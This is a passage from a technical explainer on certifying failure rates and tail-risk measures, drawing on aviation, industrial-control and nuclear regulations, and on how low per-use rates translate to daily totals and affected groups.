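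bPOE also depends on an arbitrary choice. Every threshold from 0 to just below 1 separates failures from successes equally well, and the exceedance probability is p for all of them. But bPOE is 2p at a threshold of 0.5 and 10p at 0.1.

### Systems that meet the rate but fail a CVaR limit

Royset (2018), in *Good and Bad Uncertainty*, notes that regulations commonly limit the ordinary failure probability. When losses are graded, a limit on CVaR or bPOE also limits that probability, as shown in the second and third sections, but the reverse is not true.

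Suppose a vehicle fails if it stops more than 1 metre past a line, and is allowed to fail in at most 1% of stops. The loss is the distance past the line.

| | Vehicle A | Vehicle B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in 99.5% of stops | 0 m | 0.95 m |
| Loss in the other 0.5% | 5 m | 1.2 m |
| Failure rate | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| CVaR(0.01) | 2.5 m | 1.075 m |
| bPOE at 1 m | 2.5% | 2.5% |

Both vehicles fail half as often as the rule permits. But a rule that CVaR(0.01) must be at most 1 metre, or that bPOE at 1 metre must be at most 1%, would reject both. Many people would want to reject vehicle A, which sometimes overshoots by 5 metres. Vehicle B never overshoots by more than 20 centimetres, but the CVaR and bPOE rules reject it because its successful stops are also close to the limit.

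A system whose losses exceed v with exactly the allowed probability r always fails the CVaR version, because the worst fraction r of its outcomes consists entirely of losses above v, and their average is therefore above v too. To pass, the system has to exceed v with probability below r, and how far below depends on its other losses. For example, both of Rockafellar and Royset's load-bearing designs from the third section would meet a failure limit of 5 × 10⁻⁴, but their buffered probabilities are about twice that limit.

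Raising the permitted bPOE would let more of these systems pass, but the certificate would no longer prove the original failure rate, as the third section showed for Uryasev and Pertaia's factor of e. A regulator who also cares about the size of failures can instead keep the original rate and add a second requirement, for example that the vehicle stops more than 3 metres past the line in at most 0.01% of stops.

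### Matching the wording to the quantity

| Wording of the requirement | Quantity to certify |
|---|---|
| "At most p of uses fail" | P(L > v) ≤ p, or equivalently VaR(p) ≤ v |
| "The worst 1% average at most c" | CVaR(0.01) ≤ c, or equivalently bPOE at c ≤ 0.01 |
| "Expected harm is at most h" | The mean loss, which is CVaR at α = 1 |
| "Never" | P(L > v) = 0, which requires a proof or a design rule |
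| A ladder of severities with a rate for each | One exceedance probability for each severity |

A limit on expected harm treats one accident that kills 100 people the same as 100 accidents that kill one each. In 1980, the NRC's advisory committee proposed limits of this kind for nuclear power. Its goal was fewer than two cancer deaths per 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity, with an upper limit of ten. For early deaths, it gave extra weight to accidents with many victims, which amounts to changing the loss scale.

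No number of trials can certify "never", because the upper bound on p after a failure-free test is always above zero. Engineers can instead impose a design rule. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B* (2024), guidance on aircraft systems, tells designers to assume that any single component can fail on any flight, however unlikely, and to ensure that no such failure is catastrophic. For combinations of failures, the FAA requires a catastrophe to be "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects it to happen in the operating life of all aircraft of that type. This is close to "never", but the guidance also expresses it as a rate.

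That rate is the lowest step of a ladder:

| Class | Typical effect | Permitted probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ |

A ladder uses only the order of the classes, so nobody has to decide how many injuries are as bad as one death. But its steps still imply a trade-off. Each class here may occur a hundredth as often as the one before, so the classes contribute equally to expected harm only if each is 100 times as bad as the last. The ladder also doesn't limit severity within the top class. The FAA defines "multiple" deaths as two or more, so an accident that kills two people and one that kills 300 fall under the same limit.

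### Targets in aviation, industrial control and nuclear power

The 10⁻⁹ figure applies to one type of failure, not to the whole aircraft. The International Federation of Airworthiness derives it from an overall objective of less than one accident per 10 million flight hours. The derivation assumes that a large aircraft has about 100 types of failure that could cause a fatal accident, so each type gets a hundredth of the total. This is a failure budget like those described in the fourth section. If each aircraft in a fleet of 1,000 flies 90,000 hours, a particular catastrophic failure occurring at the permitted rate has about a 9% chance of happening in the fleet, but 100 such types together would cause nine accidents on average.

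Nobody tests an aircraft for the 3 billion hours needed to certify its catastrophic failure rate directly, so manufacturers calculate that rate from the rates of simpler failures. In one of the FAA's examples, a catastrophe requires two failures. One is a hidden fault that is present with probability 1/1,000, and the other happens at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour. Multiplying the two gives 10⁻⁹ per hour. Certifying them separately would take a few thousand checks for the hidden fault and a few million hours of testing for the other failure.

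The multiplication assumes that the two failures are independent. If a common cause, such as a fire, produces both at once at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, the true rate is about 100 times the limit. The FAA therefore treats failures as a single failure, which must not be catastrophic, unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. It also generally considers a calculation insufficient on its own, because the data and methods are uncertain. For the same reason, it may accept a calculated rate of up to 3 × 10⁻⁹.

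The nuclear limits also combine two stages, but they don't assume that the stages are independent. The NRC's guidelines have included a core damage frequency of at most 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year and, for some designs, a probability of at most 0.1 that the containment fails once the core is damaged. Multiplying these gives a limit of 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year for accidents with both failures. The multiplication is valid even if core damage makes containment failure more likely, because the second probability is conditional on core damage.

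IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has separate targets for functions that act rarely and functions that act often or continuously. A function can have one of four safety integrity levels:

| Level | Rare use: average probability of failure per demand | Frequent or continuous use: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
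| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A demand is an occasion when the function has to act, such as when a valve must close because the pressure is too high. PR electronics, a manufacturer, puts the boundary between the two types of use at one demand per year. The two columns differ by a factor of 10,000, which is close to the 8,760 hours in a year, so they roughly agree at that boundary.

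The same failure probability per demand can give very different failure rates, depending on how often the demand occurs. A valve that fails in 1% of demands, the upper end of safety integrity level 2, fails about once in 1,000 years if it has to close once a decade, but about 88 times a year if it has to close every hour.

### From one use to a day or a year

Multiplying the failure rate per use by the number of uses gives the expected number of failures. If a system performs a million tasks a day, the results are:

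| Failure rate per task | Expected failures per day | Expected failures per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 100 | 36,500 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 365 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.001 | 0.37 |

At a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per task, this system fails every 14 minutes on average. Certifying that rate takes 29,956 failure-free trials, as many tasks as the system completes in 43 minutes. To fail no more than once a year on average, the system would need a rate of about 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ per task, and certifying that rate would take about three years of failure-free operation at full volume.

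The same conversion makes requirements from different industries easier to compare. A core damage frequency of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. This is about 11 times the rate permitted for one type of catastrophic failure in an aircraft, but about a ninth of the overall objective of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. Neither comparison shows which industry is safer, since core damage may not kill anyone, and a reactor runs for more hours a year than an aircraft flies.

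Calculating the chance of at least one failure requires more than the rate. For m independent uses with failure probability p, it is

1 − (1 − p)ᵐ,

or about 1 − e^(−mp) when p is small. For 100 reactors that each have a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁴ and run for 40 years, the expected number of accidents is 0.4 and the chance of at least one is 33%.

If failures are not independent, their expected number stays the same, but they can cluster on a few days. Suppose a faulty update makes every task fail on one day in 10,000, and none fail on other days. The failure rate per task is still 10⁻⁴, but instead of about 100 failures every day, there are a million on a single day about every 27 years. A requirement that limits the damage in a day should therefore define the loss for a whole day, for example as the number of failed tasks. The trials are then days rather than tasks, so showing that at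 most 1% of days exceed a limit takes 299 independent days without an exceedance.

### Why the failure rate and the confidence error stay separate

A certificate that p is at most 10⁻⁹ with 95% confidence contains two probabilities, and a regulator may want to combine them. One way, given in the first section, is to bound the chance that the next loss exceeds a certified level by α + δ. Here α is 10⁻⁹ and δ is 0.05, so the bound is about 0.05 and would barely change if the certified failure rate were a million times higher. Reducing δ to 10⁻⁹ as well would lower the bound to 2 × 10⁻⁹, but would take about 21 billion failure-free trials instead of 3 billion.

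Another candidate is the chance that a system passes the test and then fails in its next use. For a test of 299 failure-free trials, this is p(1 − p)²⁹⁹, which is at most about 0.12% for any failure probability p. This figure is lower than the certified limit of 1% partly because unreliable systems rarely pass. If a manufacturer submits only systems that fail in 1% of uses, about 5% of them pass, and the customers who buy those still face a 1% chance of failure in each use.

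Risk analysts face a similar problem when they are uncertain about a rate. The NRC compares the mean of the possible rates with its goals, but warns in its policy that using the mean does not remove the need to quantify the uncertainty. Suppose one analyst is sure that a reactor design has a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. Another thinks it is 10⁻⁶ with probability 90% and 10⁻³ with probability 10%. Both means are about 10⁻⁴. But if 100 such reactors run for ten years, the first analyst should put the chance of two or more accidents at 0.5%, and the second at 2.6%. The second figure is higher because the reactors share the same unknown rate, so if one is dangerous, all of them are. In the same way, a false certificate affects every use that relies on it.

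### Groups that always fail

A failure rate is an average over uses, so it can be low even if the system always fails for some people or under some conditions. Suppose a million people each use a system once a day, and 0.01% of uses fail. The certificate is the same whether each person experiences a failure about once in 27 years or the same 100 people experience one every day, perhaps because a speech recogniser fails on their accent.

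If a group accounts for a share w of uses and the overall failure rate is at most r, the group's failure rate can be as high as r/w. If w is r or less, every use in the group can fail.

The CVaR of a pass/fail loss is just p/α, so it contains no information about who experiences the failures. CVaR becomes useful if the loss is defined as each person's own failure rate. CVaR(0.01) is then the average failure rate among the worst-served 1% of people. Suppose the overall failure rate is 0.01%. If everyone has the same rate, CVaR is 0.01% at both α = 0.01 and α = 0.0001. If 100 people in a million always fail and the rest never do, it is 1% at α = 0.01 and 100% at α = 0.0001. But measuring this loss requires many trials with each person in the sample.

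Regulators sometimes limit the risk to a group directly. Under the NRC's policy, the risk of cancer death from a nuclear plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. A 1983 version applied this limit to the population within 50 miles of the plant. The final version of 1986 reduced the distance to 10 miles because most of the exposure would occur within that range. If people are evenly spread and all the risk falls within 10 miles, averaging over 50 miles instead makes the risk look 25 times smaller. For prompt deaths from accidents, the distance is one mile. If nobody lives that close, analysts have to assume that someone lives one mile away.

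The FAA prevents a similar dilution over time. Manufacturers normally divide the probability of a failure per flight by the length of an average flight. Suppose a failure is dangerous only during landing and has a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹ per flight. Averaged over an eight-hour flight, the probability is 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is within the limit for catastrophic failures. For risks confined to one phase of flight, the FAA instead requires manufacturers to divide by one hour, whatever the length of the flight. The result is then 4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which exceeds the limit.

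The hidden fault in the FAA's earlier example creates another such group. The average risk is 10⁻⁹ per hour, but the risk is 10⁻⁶ per hour for an aircraft that already has the fault. The regulations therefore limit both the average risk and the risk that remains once a hidden fault is present.

Certifying groups separately takes more trials. For 20 groups, a failure-rate limit of 1% in each and a total δ of 0.05, the tester needs 597 failure-free trials per group, or 11,940 altogether, compared with 299 for the average failure rate alone. The tester should also sample from each group directly, because a group that makes up 0.01% of uses would appear about once in 10,000 random trials.

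The requirement has to name the groups before the test. If a system always responds to the same input in the same way, the inputs on which it fails form a group with a failure rate of 100%. Such a system therefore can't meet a limit below 100% for every possible group if it has any failures.
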